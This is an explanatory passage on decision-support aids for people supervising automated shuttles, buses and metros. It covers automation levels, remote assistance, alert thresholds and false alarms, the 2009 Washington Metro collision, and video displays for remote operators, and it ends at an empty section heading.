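# Decision support for people who supervise automated transit vehicles

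## Automated transit and the people who supervise it

Automated transit is public transport in which software does some or all of the driving. It includes driverless metros, small electric shuttles on suburban feeder routes and, more recently, a few full-size buses. People still supervise these vehicles, from a seat on board or a desk in a control room. The transit agency (the organisation that runs the service) can give them a decision-support system, or aid, which gathers, filters or interprets information, or proposes an action, but leaves the decision to them.

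In one invented but ordinary case, a driverless shuttle with six passengers comes round a bend on a suburban street and stops behind a parked delivery van. The van fills the lane, and the software cannot lawfully steer around it because a solid line runs down the middle of the road. In a control room some kilometres away, a remote operator is watching this shuttle and four others, one of which is about to pull out of a busy stop. While the other four keep moving, the operator has to notice that the first shuttle has stopped for an obstacle that will not clear by itself, work out from the camera images whether the van's driver is coming back, and choose between waiting and letting the shuttle cross the line.

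### Two scales of automation

The usual scale for road vehicles is J3016, a standard from the engineering body SAE International, which sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. The levels depend on who performs the "dynamic driving task", which includes steering, accelerating and braking as well as watching the road and responding to what happens on it. At Levels 1 and 2 the software does part of this task and a driver does the rest. At Level 3 the software does all of it, but a person must be ready to take over on request. Level 4 doesn't need that person as long as the vehicle stays inside its operational design domain, which means the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions the automation was designed for. Level 5 automation is not restricted to such a domain.

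SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) assigns levels by the role that the design gives to the driver, system and vehicle, regardless of what each does in practice. A Level 4 label therefore does not measure safety or indicate whether anyone is aboard. An agency may run a Level 4 bus with a safety driver for years while it gathers experience.

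Railways classify automation by Grades of Automation (GoA), which depend on the staff a train needs on board. At GoA2, used on London's Victoria line, the train runs itself between stations, but a driver in the cab closes the doors, watches the track and deals with emergencies. At GoA3, used on London's Docklands Light Railway, the train needs no driver in a cab, but an attendant travels on board and can drive it if something goes wrong. At GoA4, used on Vancouver's SkyTrain, the train needs no staff on board.

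The two scales do not convert neatly, because a metro such as the SkyTrain has its track to itself. In *How to Make Sense of Bus Transit Automation?* (2022), Martelaro, Fox and colleagues describe a significant jump in complexity and risk between such closed systems and open roads, where a vehicle must handle other traffic, cyclists and pedestrians.

### Three posts, three clocks

The on-board safety operator rides in the vehicle, watches both the road and the automation, and can take control. The operator often has only a second or two to react, sometimes less. Martelaro and colleagues recount a 2017 collision in Las Vegas, in which a truck backed slowly into an automated shuttle that had correctly stopped for it. The attendant pressed the emergency button but had no time to switch to manual mode and move the shuttle out of the way. The attendant and the operating company said afterwards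 that manual mode was never meant for emergencies, which suggests that the design of the controls contributed to the collision at least as much as the lack of time did.

How often the on-board operator has to act depends heavily on the route and the vehicle. Moise (2026) reports in *Italia testează transportul public al viitorului* that during a six-month pilot in Turin that ended in March 2026, the safety operator of an eight-seat minibus took control 640 times in 1,280 kilometres, or once every two kilometres. Moise rightly warns that the total does not separate software errors from precautions and ordinary traffic situations, so it is a much better measure of how busy the operator was than of how bad the software was.

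A remote operator sits in a control room and monitors or assists automated road vehicles. A vehicle that needs help has usually already slowed or stopped, like the shuttle behind the van, so the operator can take tens of seconds or even minutes to respond. The operator is under pressure because traffic is queuing behind the shuttle and passengers want to know what is going on.

A controller manages a whole line or network, such as a metro. Some of the work, such as holding a train at a platform or turning one back early, takes place over minutes. Tools that suit this work well may still be useless when an obstacle on the track requires a response within seconds. In May 2023 a construction crane fell onto the line in front of a stationary driverless train in Taichung, Taiwan. Staff on the spot called the control centre, but applying the emergency brakes from there would have taken about 20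 seconds, too long to keep the train from setting off and hitting the crane.

### Monitoring, assisting and driving from a distance

The literature commonly splits remote work into three types. Remote monitoring means watching data and video from a vehicle without influencing its movement. Remote assistance means giving the vehicle information, advice or permission while its automation keeps driving. Remote driving means steering, accelerating and braking the vehicle in real time from elsewhere. An operator who studies the camera images of the van is monitoring, one who permits the shuttle to cross the solid line is assisting, and one who steers the shuttle around the van by video is driving.

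It can be hard to tell whether a remote operator is assisting or driving, for example when the operator draws a path on a screen or has a steering wheel on the desk. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) classifies the operator's role by how the vehicle uses the operator's input, regardless of the equipment on the desk. Driving software first senses (detects objects, identifies them and predicts where they will go), then plans (chooses a manoeuvre, a path and a speed), and then acts, when controllers turn the plan into steering, throttle and braking. The operator is assisting if the vehicle processes the input at the sensing or planning stage, and driving if the input goes straight to the controllers or actuators.

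By this test, an operator who draws a path is assisting, provided the software still checks the path and can replan it. Using a steering wheel does not determine the operator's role. Shi and colleagues imagine a vehicle that has classified a shadow or a road marking as an obstacle. The operator turns the wheel, or holds it straight, to show how a driver would treat the supposed obstacle. The vehicle uses that movement only as evidence about what lies ahead, so the operator is still assisting.

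Shi and colleagues do not treat monitoring as a separate form of remote operation, because people monitor effectively only when they know what to look for. However, they require it in one kind of assistance. When an operator marks an area as drivable although the software has detected an object there, the vehicle may ignore the object and leave its operational design domain, outside which the automation cannot reliably avoid a collision. Someone must then watch the manoeuvre to its end. If the vehicle stays within its domain, the operator may release the manoeuvre and look away. This difference matters a great deal to an operator with four other shuttles, but it is hard to tell from the desk which situation applies.

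The framework is a proposal about vocabulary, based on how driving software is built, not on experiments. The boundaries between its categories are not quite settled. Wolf and others had earlier defined a separate category, remote intervention, for commands such as starting a safe stop or switching the automation off, whereas the 2026 paper gives deactivating a defective vehicle as an example of assistance. But the framework's central test does establish who is driving at a given moment, and questions of liability, training and screen design all depend on that.

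### Why the vehicle has to stop without help

When a vehicle cannot safely continue, it should reach a minimal risk condition, a stable state that is usually a stop. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) restates SAE's definition, which gives the purpose as reducing the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not be completed. FAME's *Dynamic driving task fallback* (2024), an entry in a European taxonomy, points out that a system able to do all the driving in its domain may still be unable to reach that condition.

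At Level 3, a person must take over when the automated system cannot continue. SAE International (2016) expected a Level 3 system to keep driving for at least several seconds after requesting a takeover, so that the person could respond. At Levels 4 and 5, the system must be able to reach the minimal risk condition itself. The shuttle needs this ability because it has no driver on board and its remote operator may be looking at another vehicle. Even an operator who is looking at the right vehicle needs time to make sense of the scene, and the wireless link may drop just when trouble starts. A stop that depended on human approval would fail in all of these situations.

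The person's remaining work comes mostly after the vehicle stops. German law has divided the work this way since 2021, as Shi and colleagues describe. The vehicle must go into a minimal risk condition when it reaches its system limits or the edge of its licensed area, when something breaks, or when carrying on would mean breaking a traffic rule, such as the one about solid lines. It must alert a "technical supervisor" and supply the information the supervisor needs. The supervisor judges the situation and either releases a manoeuvre the vehicle offers or suggests another, and the vehicle must check the manoeuvre and refuse it if it might endanger anybody. The law does not generally require the supervisor to watch the vehicle all the time. After a minimal risk manoeuvre, though, the supervisor must establish and document what triggered it and whether it was necessary before the vehicle leaves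 the minimal risk condition. Shi and colleagues class this role as remote assistance. Germany has allowed remote driving only since December 2025, under an ordinance limited to five years.

A vehicle in a minimal risk condition is still not safe, because other road users keep moving. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Göteborg gir opp selvkjørende buss* reports that in May 2026 a tram ran into the back of an automated bus in central Gothenburg, about an hour after the bus had entered service there. The Straits Times's *30 self-driving vehicles logged nearly 190,000km on S'pore roads* reports that motorists in Singapore ran into two automated vehicles that had slowed down smoothly. Neither report describes a minimal risk stop, but a shuttle standing in a live lane just past a bend faces the same kind of danger. If an operator takes two minutes to deal with the van, the shuttle is exposed to that danger for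 those two minutes.

### What the operator has to know, and how much there is to do

Human-factors researchers use two ideas to describe the state of a person in this position. The first is situation awareness, which Mica Endsley divided into three levels in a 1995 account that the field still uses. Level one is perceiving what matters, here the van, the solid line and a cyclist in the opposite lane. Level two is understanding it. The van has its hazard lights on and its rear doors open, so somebody is unloading and the van will not move for a while. Level three is anticipating what comes next, here that the cyclist and the shuttle will meet beside the van if the shuttle pulls out now. An operator can succeed at one level and fail at the next, for example by seeing every object on excellent video but mistaking a parked van for one waiting in traffic.

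The second idea is workload, the demand a task places on a person relative to their capacity for it. The van is light work for someone watching one shuttle but heavy work for someone watching five when a second shuttle stops. Automation can change the kind of work without reducing it. Martelaro and colleagues draw on aviation, where pilots' work shifted from physical towards mental effort, and argue that operators of automated vehicles will be left with the hardest situations once software handles the routine ones.

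An aid can improve one of these and worsen the other. Three extra camera views may well help the operator find the cyclist, but they are also three more things to look at.

### Four places where an aid can enter

Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published a model for sorting such aids in 2000, and Shi and colleagues based their own framework partly on it. The model starts from a simple account of what people do, in which they take in information, make sense of it, decide, and respond. A machine could do work that corresponds to each step, and a designer can automate each kind of work to a different degree.

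| Stage | The operator's problem at the van | What an aid could do |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Finding the shuttle that has stopped | Bring its front camera to the main screen |
| Analysing it | Telling a parked van from a queue | Show how long the van has stood still and mark oncoming traffic |
| Selecting a decision | Waiting, passing, or sending someone | Propose a path round the van for approval |
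| Acting | Getting the shuttle past | Turn the approval into a command for the shuttle's automation |

Shi and colleagues caution that the model does not capture the full complexity of human thinking, and operators do move back and forth between stages. An operator may tentatively decide to pass the van and only then look for cyclists. The stages are still useful because mistakes have different consequences at each one. If an aid brings up the wrong camera, the operator has a fair chance of noticing. If it proposes a path that overlooks the cyclist, the operator receives a finished answer and has to deliberately go back to the images to find the mistake. Help at the later stages saves more effort, partly by reducing how much the operator checks.

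### Who is on board in late 2026

A few services now run without a safety operator in the vehicle. On 24 June 2026, the buses on line 301 in Tampere, Finland, began running without one, under remote monitoring and as part of the regular network, according to the City of Tampere's *Driverless robot bus* (2026). They hold 12 passengers, travel at up to 25 kilometres an hour, and stop automatically when the system detects an obstacle or anything unusual, according to Kaleva's *Robottibussit huristelevat nyt Tampereella ilman turvakuljettajia* (2026). Norway's road authority has approved a bus in Stavanger for regular service without a safety driver, according to electrive's *Autonomous bus without safety driver hits road in Norway* (2026). At Tallinn Airport, eight-seat shuttles carry maintenance staff and equipment between hangars with no safety operator aboard.

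Other automated services keep staff on board. In Munich, a twelve-metre electric bus is due to carry passengers on line 178 from mid-November, with safety staff aboard to take over in an emergency, according to inSüdthüringen's *Verkehr der Zukunft*. The Straits Times article *No hands on steering wheel, but fully alert* describes safety operators riding in the shuttles in Singapore's Punggol district. Gothenburg has given up its city-centre pilot, and the project's leader told a local newspaper that traffic there is too complex for the current technology.

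On automated buses in Cambridge, England, someone sits in the driving seat because British law still requires it. Wolmar (2026), in *The useless bus*, doubts that removing this person would save money. He estimates that a driver for a bus running twelve hours a day costs little more than £75,000 (presumably a year), and compares this with the cost of the sensors and the team needed to oversee the service. His figures are rough and he is an avowed sceptic, but his point about the team is a good one. The Tallinn shuttles still need one remote supervisor per vehicle, according to AviationPros' *Autonomous Shuttles Begin Driverless Airside Operations at Tallinn Airport*, so moving the job from the shuttle to a desk has not reduced staffing. Their manufacturer, Auve Tech, is developing systems that would let one supervisor oversee several shuttles.

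## Alerts that show which vehicle needs help

One person can oversee several shuttles only if most of them need no help most of the time and alerts identify the one that does. An alert largely determines which vehicle the operator looks at next, though it doesn't propose a manoeuvre. A late alert delays every later step, and an alert about a vehicle that doesn't need help draws the operator's attention away from the others.

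### From a stop to a coloured border

An alert starts from data the vehicle sends. The driving software can request help when it finds no lawful path. A timer can count how long the vehicle has stood still. Fault signals cover problems such as a door that has not closed, a blocked sensor, or regular data messages that have stopped arriving.

A request is the most informative of these because it can include a reason, but the software can send one only for a problem it has recognised. If the software mistakes the delivery van ahead of the shuttle for the last car in a queue, the shuttle will wait indefinitely without sending a request. A timer counts how long the shuttle has been stopped however the software has classified the van, but it also counts the time spent at every red light.

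A rule or a statistical model then turns the data into a score. A simple rule might raise the score when a vehicle has stood for 30 seconds with its doors closed and no red light ahead. A model might use data from thousands of earlier stops to estimate the probability that the current stop will need human help. The system alerts the operator if the score reaches a threshold.

The alert may be a coloured border around the vehicle's camera picture, a sound, a line of text, or a combination of these. The operator can quickly spot a coloured border among five pictures, but it conveys very little. Text can explain why the vehicle stopped, though the operator has to read it. A sound reaches an operator who is looking elsewhere, but everyone else in the room hears it too.

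When the shuttle stops behind the van, the rule might not trigger an alert for the first 30 seconds, because a stop behind another vehicle is usually just traffic. If oncoming cars have passed by then and nothing ahead has moved, the score would cross the threshold. The border would turn amber, and a text would give the reason for the stop. The delay loses the operator 30 seconds, but it prevents the same alert from appearing at every junction.

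### Requests for help and unaided noticing

The alternative to alerts is to let operators watch and step in when they see trouble. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, studied how people do this. They asked 27 staff and doctoral students at two Australian research institutions to watch a simulated tracked robot explore four tunnels. The researchers built a failure into each run and recorded the robot's movements in advance, so everyone saw the same run until they intervened. To intervene, participants marked a point on the map for the robot to drive to.

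The 11 novices stepped in significantly earlier than the 11 intermediate and five experienced users. When the researchers ran the simulation forward, the robots that novices had redirected did not cover a significantly larger area than a robot left alone, but those redirected by the more practised participants did. Among the 19 people who rated their confidence, the novices were about as confident as the experienced users. In one tunnel, the robot did better without any human help. There it wrongly chose a long passage it had already explored over a short new one, and only a few participants noticed, presumably because a robot that keeps moving doesn't look as if it is in trouble.

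Most participants, especially the novices, said afterwards that they would prefer the robot to ask for help. The robot never asked during the study, so the results don't show whether requests would have improved the timing of their interventions. The differences between groups are also less certain than the published significance levels suggest, because the experienced group had only five users and the analysis appears to treat the 108 interventions (27 people, four tunnels each) as if each came from a different person.

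A tunnel robot is very different from a bus, and these participants had only one robot to watch. An operator supervising five shuttles would probably notice less. The study gives some support for having vehicles request help, particularly for new operators, but not for relying on requests alone. The software can fail to detect that a vehicle is in difficulty, so timers and visual monitoring by the operator are still needed.

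### Hits, misses and false alarms

Signal detection theory provides four terms for judging alerts. An alert is a hit if the vehicle needs help and a false alarm if it doesn't. When no alert appears, the result is a miss if the vehicle needs help and a correct rejection if it doesn't.

The detector's detection rate, H, is the share of stops needing help that produce an alert. Its false-alarm rate, F, is the share of stops not needing help that produce one. Suppliers can quote both rates, but an operator who sees an alert wants to know how likely it is to be true. That also depends on p, the share of all stops that need help.

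The derivation takes a few lines. Of N stops, pN need help, and these produce HpN true alerts. The other (1 − p)N stops need none, and they produce F(1 − p)N false alerts. Dividing the true alerts by all alerts, N cancels out:

share of alerts that are true = pH / (pH + (1 − p)F)

Suppose a fleet makes 1,000 stops a day and 20 of them need help. The table compares a sensitive alert setting with a strict one.

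| | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 95% | 80% |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 1% |
| True alerts per day | 19 | 16 |
| False alerts per day | 49 | about 10 |
| Share of alerts that are true | 28% | 62% |
| Cases missed per day | 1 | 4 |

If vehicles need help at 20 of 1,000 stops, a detector with 95% detection and a 5% false alarm rate produces 19 true alerts and 49 false ones, so nearly three of every four alerts are false. With the strict setting, most alerts are worth answering, but the detector misses four vehicles a day that need help.

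As driving software improves, a larger share of alerts will be false. If only five stops in 1,000 needed help, the sensitive setting would still produce about 50 false alerts a day, but fewer than five true ones. The share of true alerts would fall to about 9%, even though the detector had not changed. An agency that tunes its alerts during a trial, when vehicles get stuck often, should therefore expect to retune them as the software improves.

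### Which threshold for which hazard

Lowering a threshold raises both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. In the example, moving from the strict setting to the sensitive one catches three more cases a day but adds about 39 false alarms, or 13 for each extra case. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how serious a miss is compared with a false alarm.

According to decision theory, an alert is worth giving when q times the harm of a miss exceeds (1 − q) times the harm of a false alarm, where q is the probability that the vehicle needs help. If the two are equally harmful, the threshold for q is 50%. If a miss is 99 times as harmful, the threshold is 1%, and an operator should expect many false alarms even from a perfectly tuned system.

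Using the same alert threshold for every stopped shuttle is a poor design. A shuttle standing across tram tracks or just past a blind bend should trigger an alert within seconds, even on slight evidence of a problem, because other traffic may hit it. A shuttle at a kerb with its doors open can stand for a minute or two before anyone needs to look, because the worst likely result is a late departure. A passenger's emergency button should reach a person every time, no matter how many past presses were false alarms.

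The trade-off between missed cases and false alarms is less severe for stopped vehicles, because the system can check them again. If a stopped shuttle produces no alert after ten seconds, a check at 60 seconds can still catch it, so the alert is late rather than missed. The later check also has better evidence, because most routine stops have ended by then. Suppose the system checked again half a minute after each alert in the sensitive setting, and kept 95% of the true alerts but only 20% of the false ones. About 18 true alerts and ten false ones would remain. That is two more true alerts than in the strict setting, with the same number of false ones, but they would arrive 30 seconds later. A new kind of evidence, such as a traffic light that has changed or a car ahead that has pulled away, can bring a similar improvement without the wait.

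None of this helps with a hazard that develops faster than a person can respond, as in the Taichung crane collision. Such hazards need automatic protection on the vehicle or the track. (Takeover warnings for on-board operators work within a few seconds too, and have problems of their own.)

### A missing amber border in Coventry

In a simulation at Coventry University, operators missed less without an alert than with one. Bogg and Birrell (2026), who report the result in *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, had expected them to miss more.

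The wider study was about how many vehicles one person can supervise. The 24 participants played remote operators who only monitored vehicles. They had to spot any vehicle that had become stuck or had stopped driving itself, and assign it to a separate, imaginary operator who would deal with it. Each participant completed four 15-minute trials, with fleets of three, five, seven and nine simulated vehicles, all shown as videos on one 50-inch screen.

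Vehicles halted often, for about 20 seconds on average. Some halts, such as those for red lights or boarding passengers, were distractors that participants should have ignored. Others, averaging 51 seconds, were "call dilemmas" designed to prompt an intervention. In these, the vehicle sent a request for help, stayed stopped after a light turned green, was blocked by other vehicles at a junction, or stopped for no stated reason. Each vehicle had roughly one dilemma every ten minutes, so a participant with nine vehicles faced almost one a minute, probably far more than any agency would tolerate in service.

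The display for each vehicle showed its forward video, a stopwatch timing how long it had been stationary, a text message giving the reason for the stop, and a coloured border. The text could add "Possible Assistance Needed" or "Assistance Needed". A green border meant that the vehicle was moving. Amber meant that it had been stationary for at least ten seconds, which happened in about 68% of halts. Red meant that it had stopped and could not determine whether it could move again.

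To test the amber alert, the researchers withheld it once in each trial, on the last halt of one vehicle. The vehicle stood for much longer than ten seconds, but its border never changed. For each participant, half of these halts were dilemmas and half were long distractors. The amber border significantly reduced interventions, both where help was needed (p = .004) and where it wasn't (p = .002).

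Bogg and Birrell explain this by a pressure to act, because observers feel uneasy about an unfinished event and doing something feels more responsible than waiting. On their reading, the amber border relieves the pressure by making the vehicle seem aware of its situation. They point out that participants were more likely to intervene the longer a vehicle stood (r = .83), and that passenger stops, the longest distractors at 45 seconds on average, drew 54% of all unneeded interventions. One participant described starting to suspect a malfunction as a stop continued without news.

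The explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't rule out simpler ones. Alerts were missing only at a vehicle's last halt in a trial, so fatigue, a growing readiness to act or other changes towards the end of the 15 minutes could have contributed to the effect. Each participant encountered only four such halts, two of each sort. No group worked without alerts throughout, so the result applies only to the absence of an alert that people had learned to expect.

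The meanings of the colours raise another difficulty. The researchers thought of amber as a risk alert, but they told participants that it meant a stop the vehicle judged "likely temporarily", so someone who saw amber and waited was following instructions. When amber failed to appear, the border would have stayed green, the colour for a moving vehicle, even though the picture showed the vehicle standing still with its stopwatch running. A participant could reasonably conclude that the display or the vehicle was faulty and call for help, without any unconscious urge to act. Longer stops also give people more time to intervene, which could explain the correlation with duration.

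The text of the vehicle's message influenced participants most. When it asked for an intervention, they made one 92% of the time, and when it did not ask, they refrained 94% of the time. The 92% is encouraging for designers who want vehicles to send requests. The 94% is harder to interpret because the cases without a request included many ordinary waits that any attentive person would have left alone, but also stops without explanation, where following the message meant leaving the vehicle stuck.

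Bogg and Birrell recommend a confirming message when the vehicle is performing as expected and no message when it is unsure. Confirming messages are sensible, particularly for passenger stops, where participants suggested updates on who was still boarding. Showing no message when the vehicle is unsure is risky, because the screen would look the same if the display or data link had failed. An explicit message that the vehicle is unsure would avoid this.

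### The 2009 Washington Metro collision

The Coventry participants saw alerts for a few minutes at a time and had little chance to grow tired of them. Washington Metro controllers had worked with their alerts for years when, on 22 June 2009, a Red Line train hit the back of a stopped train near Fort Totten station. The collision killed nine people, including the operator of the moving train, and ambulances took 52 to hospital. The following account comes from *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator.

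The Metro detects trains with track circuits. A transmitter at one end of a section of track sends an audio-frequency signal through the rails to a receiver at the other end. If the signal arrives, the system treats the section as vacant. A train's wheels divert the signal before it reaches the receiver, and the system then treats the section as occupied and holds following trains back. Five days before the collision, a crew had replaced a component of the circuit near Fort Totten and turned up the transmitter's power to suit it. At the new setting, a stray oscillation in the electronics reached the receiver, and the system treated it as the real signal. From then on, the circuit missed almost every train that crossed it.

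For five days this did no visible harm. A train that entered the section lost its speed commands, began to slow, and coasted into the next section, where the control system detected it again. On the 22nd, a train moving at about 25 mph in heavy traffic stopped entirely inside the faulty section. The control system registered the track as empty and commanded the train behind to proceed at 55 mph. A bend and a fence hid the stopped train from the second train's operator, who applied the emergency brake when it came into view, but too late to prevent a collision. Track power was lost in the collision 48 seconds after the speed command was restored.

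The control centre had alarms for malfunctioning track circuits. One kind went off about 5,000 times a week, when a circuit registered as occupied with no train near it. The other went off about 3,000 times a week, when a circuit registered as vacant where a train should have been. Together they averaged one alarm every 76 seconds, spread over three control desks. The agency had classed both kinds as minor. If nobody acknowledged a minor alarm within 60 seconds, the computer acknowledged and deleted it. A symbol stayed on the track diagram only while the circuit appeared faulty.

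The faulty circuit would have set off such alarms repeatedly during the five days, and they would have vanished in the same way. Train operators did not report the circuit either. IEEE Spectrum's *US Safety Board Determines DC Metro Crash Was Failure* quotes the investigators' explanation that trains often lost speed commands briefly in normal operation.

The software also had a rule for "ghost trains", images that erratic circuits created where no train existed. If a train disappeared completely from the track data for 30 seconds, the software removed it from the screen without an alarm. It did this more than 1,000 times a week. A real train standing inside a circuit that couldn't detect it would produce much the same data as a ghost train.

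The NTSB concluded that the controllers could not have been expected to know of the impending collision. The number of alarms would have "thoroughly desensitized" them, and it was unclear how they were supposed to respond to one. The display was also not designed to warn of an imminent collision. Better alarms would probably not have saved the train in the last 48 seconds. But the deleted alarms could have given five days' notice of a dangerous fault, and maintenance engineers were the people who most needed it.

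Those engineers had once had a more selective alert. In 2005, a circuit elsewhere on the network failed in the same way, and two train operators braked by hand. They estimated that they stopped 50 and 20 feet short of the train ahead. Engineers then wrote a program to search the stored data for any circuit that went vacant less than three seconds after the next one became occupied, because even a short train cannot clear a section that fast. They ran it weekly at first, then handed it to the maintenance department and recommended running it monthly, but the agency could find no records that the department did so. Engineers had also devised an improved circuit test that would have exposed the fault at Fort Totten, but none of the technicians investigators interviewed knew about it. The investigators cited the faulty circuit and the neglected test in their statement of probable cause. The flood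 of alarms explains why a second chance to find the fault was missed.

### How false alarms erode response

Many of the Metro's alarms came from circuits that really were malfunctioning. But an accurate alarm that requires no action from the person who receives it has the same effect as a false one, because the person learns that ignoring it has no consequences.

Operators tend to put less effort into responding to alerts that are often false. If 28% of alerts are true, an operator will sensibly finish the current job before turning to a new one, and the 19 vehicles that do need help wait along with the 49 that don't. Checking 49 false alerts at a minute each also takes up most of an hour every day, during which the operator is not looking at anything else. Eventually some people mute the sound or acknowledge alerts by reflex. Human-factors researchers distinguish compliance, acting when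 an alert appears, from reliance, assuming that all is well when none does. False alarms most directly reduce compliance, while misses reduce reliance.

This affects how designers should set alert thresholds, because each false alarm slightly weakens the response to every later alert, including alerts about other hazards. Adding one more warning "just in case" draws attention away from the existing warnings. A threshold low enough for a grave hazard is therefore practical only if there are few alerts for trivial ones.

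The Washington investigators inferred from the number of alarms that controllers had become desensitised, but did not measure how quickly controllers answered them. The inference is persuasive at 8,000 alarms a week but a poor guide to the effect of 49 false alerts a day. An agency would have to measure its own operators' response times to determine that effect.

### Grouping, priorities and suppression

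The most dependable way to reduce alarms is to fix what causes them. About 100 of the Metro's roughly 3,000 track circuits produced most of its alarms, so a modest maintenance programme could have reduced the alarms without hiding any. For automated shuttles, a similar source of repeated alarms might be a single junction where parked vans block the lane every morning. After the collision, the Metro started work on a real-time alert for undetected trains, first by reducing the false alarms from its 2005 program.

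When the causes of alerts can't be removed quickly, grouping the alerts helps. If a network fault halts five shuttles at once, one alert listing all five is easier to handle than five separate alerts. Grouping over time can also expose a pattern, such as one circuit failing under train after train. But grouping can hide an unrelated problem. If one of the five shuttles stopped because a passenger collapsed, it looks in the list like the four that lost their connection. And a weekly list would not have made the Fort Totten circuit obvious, because it would have included a hundred other bad circuits, most of them harmless.

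Ranking alerts by priority lets an operator deal with the most serious one first, provided the ranking reflects the hazard. But the ranking is set in advance, usually with the common case in mind. The Metro ranked circuit alarms low because most came from circuits that flickered harmlessly, so an alarm from a circuit that was failing to detect trains also ranked low. The Metro also deleted unanswered alerts after a minute. Ranking alerts by location and duration as well as type would reduce the risk of overlooking a serious one, as would raising the priority of an alert the longer it goes unanswered.

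Suppression is the most dangerous remedy because it removes alerts altogether, so supervisors see no sign of its mistakes. The rule that cleared away ghost trains was a reasonable response to a real nuisance, but it could not distinguish a ghost from a real train that the circuits had stopped detecting. An agency that suppresses alerts can at least log them and assign a named person to read the log, which the 2005 program failed to do.

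Consistency between desks also matters, because controllers change shifts and cover for one another. In 2015, federal inspectors listed the Metro control system's display of the network's status among several serious safety lapses in the control centre, according to the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission's *Audit of the Department of Rail Transportation* (2020). The commission's *Audit of Metrorail's Control Center and Rail Operations* (2025) found that alarm layouts in that system still varied from desk to desk and that the agency did not train staff to arrange their alarm screens. A controller who takes over a colleague's desk in an emergency may therefore have to look for an alarm before reading it.

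## Displays that help a remote operator understand the scene

When a remote operator opens an alert from a shuttle stopped behind a van, the video shows a street that the operator may not have looked at for several minutes. A driver on board would have watched the van come into view, but the operator has to work out what happened before the alert while traffic builds up behind the shuttle.

The operator needs to know the layout of the road, including the solid line and the bend just behind the shuttle, and who else is using it, here a cyclist in the opposite lane and a van driver who is somewhere indoors. The shuttle's next move is harder to see. It may wait or creep forward, and an operator who guesses wrong may approve an action that no longer fits the situation. The operator also needs to know why the shuttle stopped, which is probably because of the van but could be because of a door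 fault that happened at the same moment. The display should also show the six passengers aboard, one of whom may have stood up.

The vehicle should give its reason for stopping whenever it has one. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* (Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues, 2021) describes field trials by Scholtz and colleagues in which people remotely helped semi-autonomous vehicles across several kinds of terrain. The operators took about 29 seconds to understand the situation when the vehicle reported that its plan had failed, and 162 seconds when it could not identify a cause. A vehicle that can't identify a cause is probably in a more unusual situation, so the missing message may not account for the whole difference.

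### What video leaves out

It is harder to judge the gap between a van and a cyclist on a screen than through a windscreen. When someone sitting in a shuttle moves their head slightly, the van shifts against the houses behind it, which helps them judge distance. A fixed forward camera gives less of this cue, called motion parallax, and a blurred picture weakens the other depth cues.

The control room may receive no sound from the street, or only poor sound that competes with the room's noise. The operator could miss a siren behind the shuttle or a van's engine starting. The operator also can't feel braking or bumps, which makes speed hard to judge. Remote operators are in no personal danger, and according to a review by Mutzenich and colleagues, some have said the work can feel like a game.

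Remote operation also limits peripheral vision. A person in the street notices movement at the edge of their vision and turns towards it, but an operator sees only what the cameras cover and the screens can fit. Video delay makes these problems worse. However, cameras can show the front, sides and rear at the same time, which no driver can see.

Some of these losses matter more for remote driving than for remote assistance. An operator who approves a path and leaves the driving to the automation doesn't need to feel the brakes. They still need to judge depth and speed, because the decision to pass the van depends on when the cyclist will reach it. In an experiment by Lu and colleagues, which the review also covers, people needed between 7 and 20 seconds of video to reproduce the positions of cars on a three-lane road, but 20 seconds or more to judge the cars' relative speeds. The operator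 may therefore know where the cyclist is well before they can tell how soon the cyclist will reach the van.

### What people notice in a driving video

Researchers often test situation awareness by freezing a simulation and asking set questions, so they learn only about what they thought to ask. *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles* (Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues, 2021) used open questions instead. Ten British drivers watched eight silent clips filmed from a car on motorways, A roads, country lanes and residential streets. When each clip stopped, they said aloud what was happening and what they thought would happen next. The researchers sorted the answers into a taxonomy with six themes for comprehension and four for prediction. The van examples in this table are invented.

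| Theme | Share of items mentioned | Example at the van |
|---|---|---|
| **What is happening** | | |
| Road and surroundings | 30% | A solid line, houses on both sides |
| Manoeuvres under way | 23% | The shuttle has stopped |
| Own vehicle's position, speed and choices | 21% | Too close to the van to see past it |
| Other vehicles | 21% | A delivery van with its doors open |
| Pedestrians and other road users | 5% | A cyclist in the opposite lane |
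| Hazards to guard against | 1% | Keeping a distance from the van |
| **What will happen next** | | |
| Own vehicle's next actions | 43% | Pulling out when the lane is clear |
| Other road users' next actions | 25% | The cyclist carries on |
| Possible hazards | 19% | The van's driver steps into the road |
| Changes in the road ahead | 13% | The street narrows |

One clip showed a courier company's van. Everyone mentioned it, and its livery led to a prediction that the driver was looking for somewhere to stop and deliver a parcel. This kind of inference would be very useful to an operator deciding whether to wait, but it requires a picture sharp enough to show a logo. It also shows how closely understanding and prediction are linked, which is why Mutzenich and colleagues doubt that people build awareness one level at a time.

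The percentages are a poor guide to how much screen space each theme should get. The clips contained few pedestrians, which may be why people rarely mentioned them. Participants had also heard a sample answer that described houses, trees, cars, a signpost and a cyclist, and this may have encouraged them to talk about the scenery. One person reported 90% less than another, perhaps because the first spoke more tersely. The researchers left errors out of the count, such as a second roundabout that didn't exist, so the percentages are little help in judging how accurate people were. Some participants misjudged the car's speed.

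The researchers added a small rear-view picture to the top left corner of half of the clips. It had no clear effect on what people reported. One participant ignored it at first because he didn't know what it was, and another was concentrating on the road ahead. A designer should therefore know what particular question each extra view is meant to help the operator answer.

The taxonomy has a large gap for a transit agency. The clips came from an ordinary car with a driver, so nobody had to explain why the automation had stopped, predict what it would do next or check on passengers. A display for remote operators has to support these tasks as well.

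### What goes on the screens

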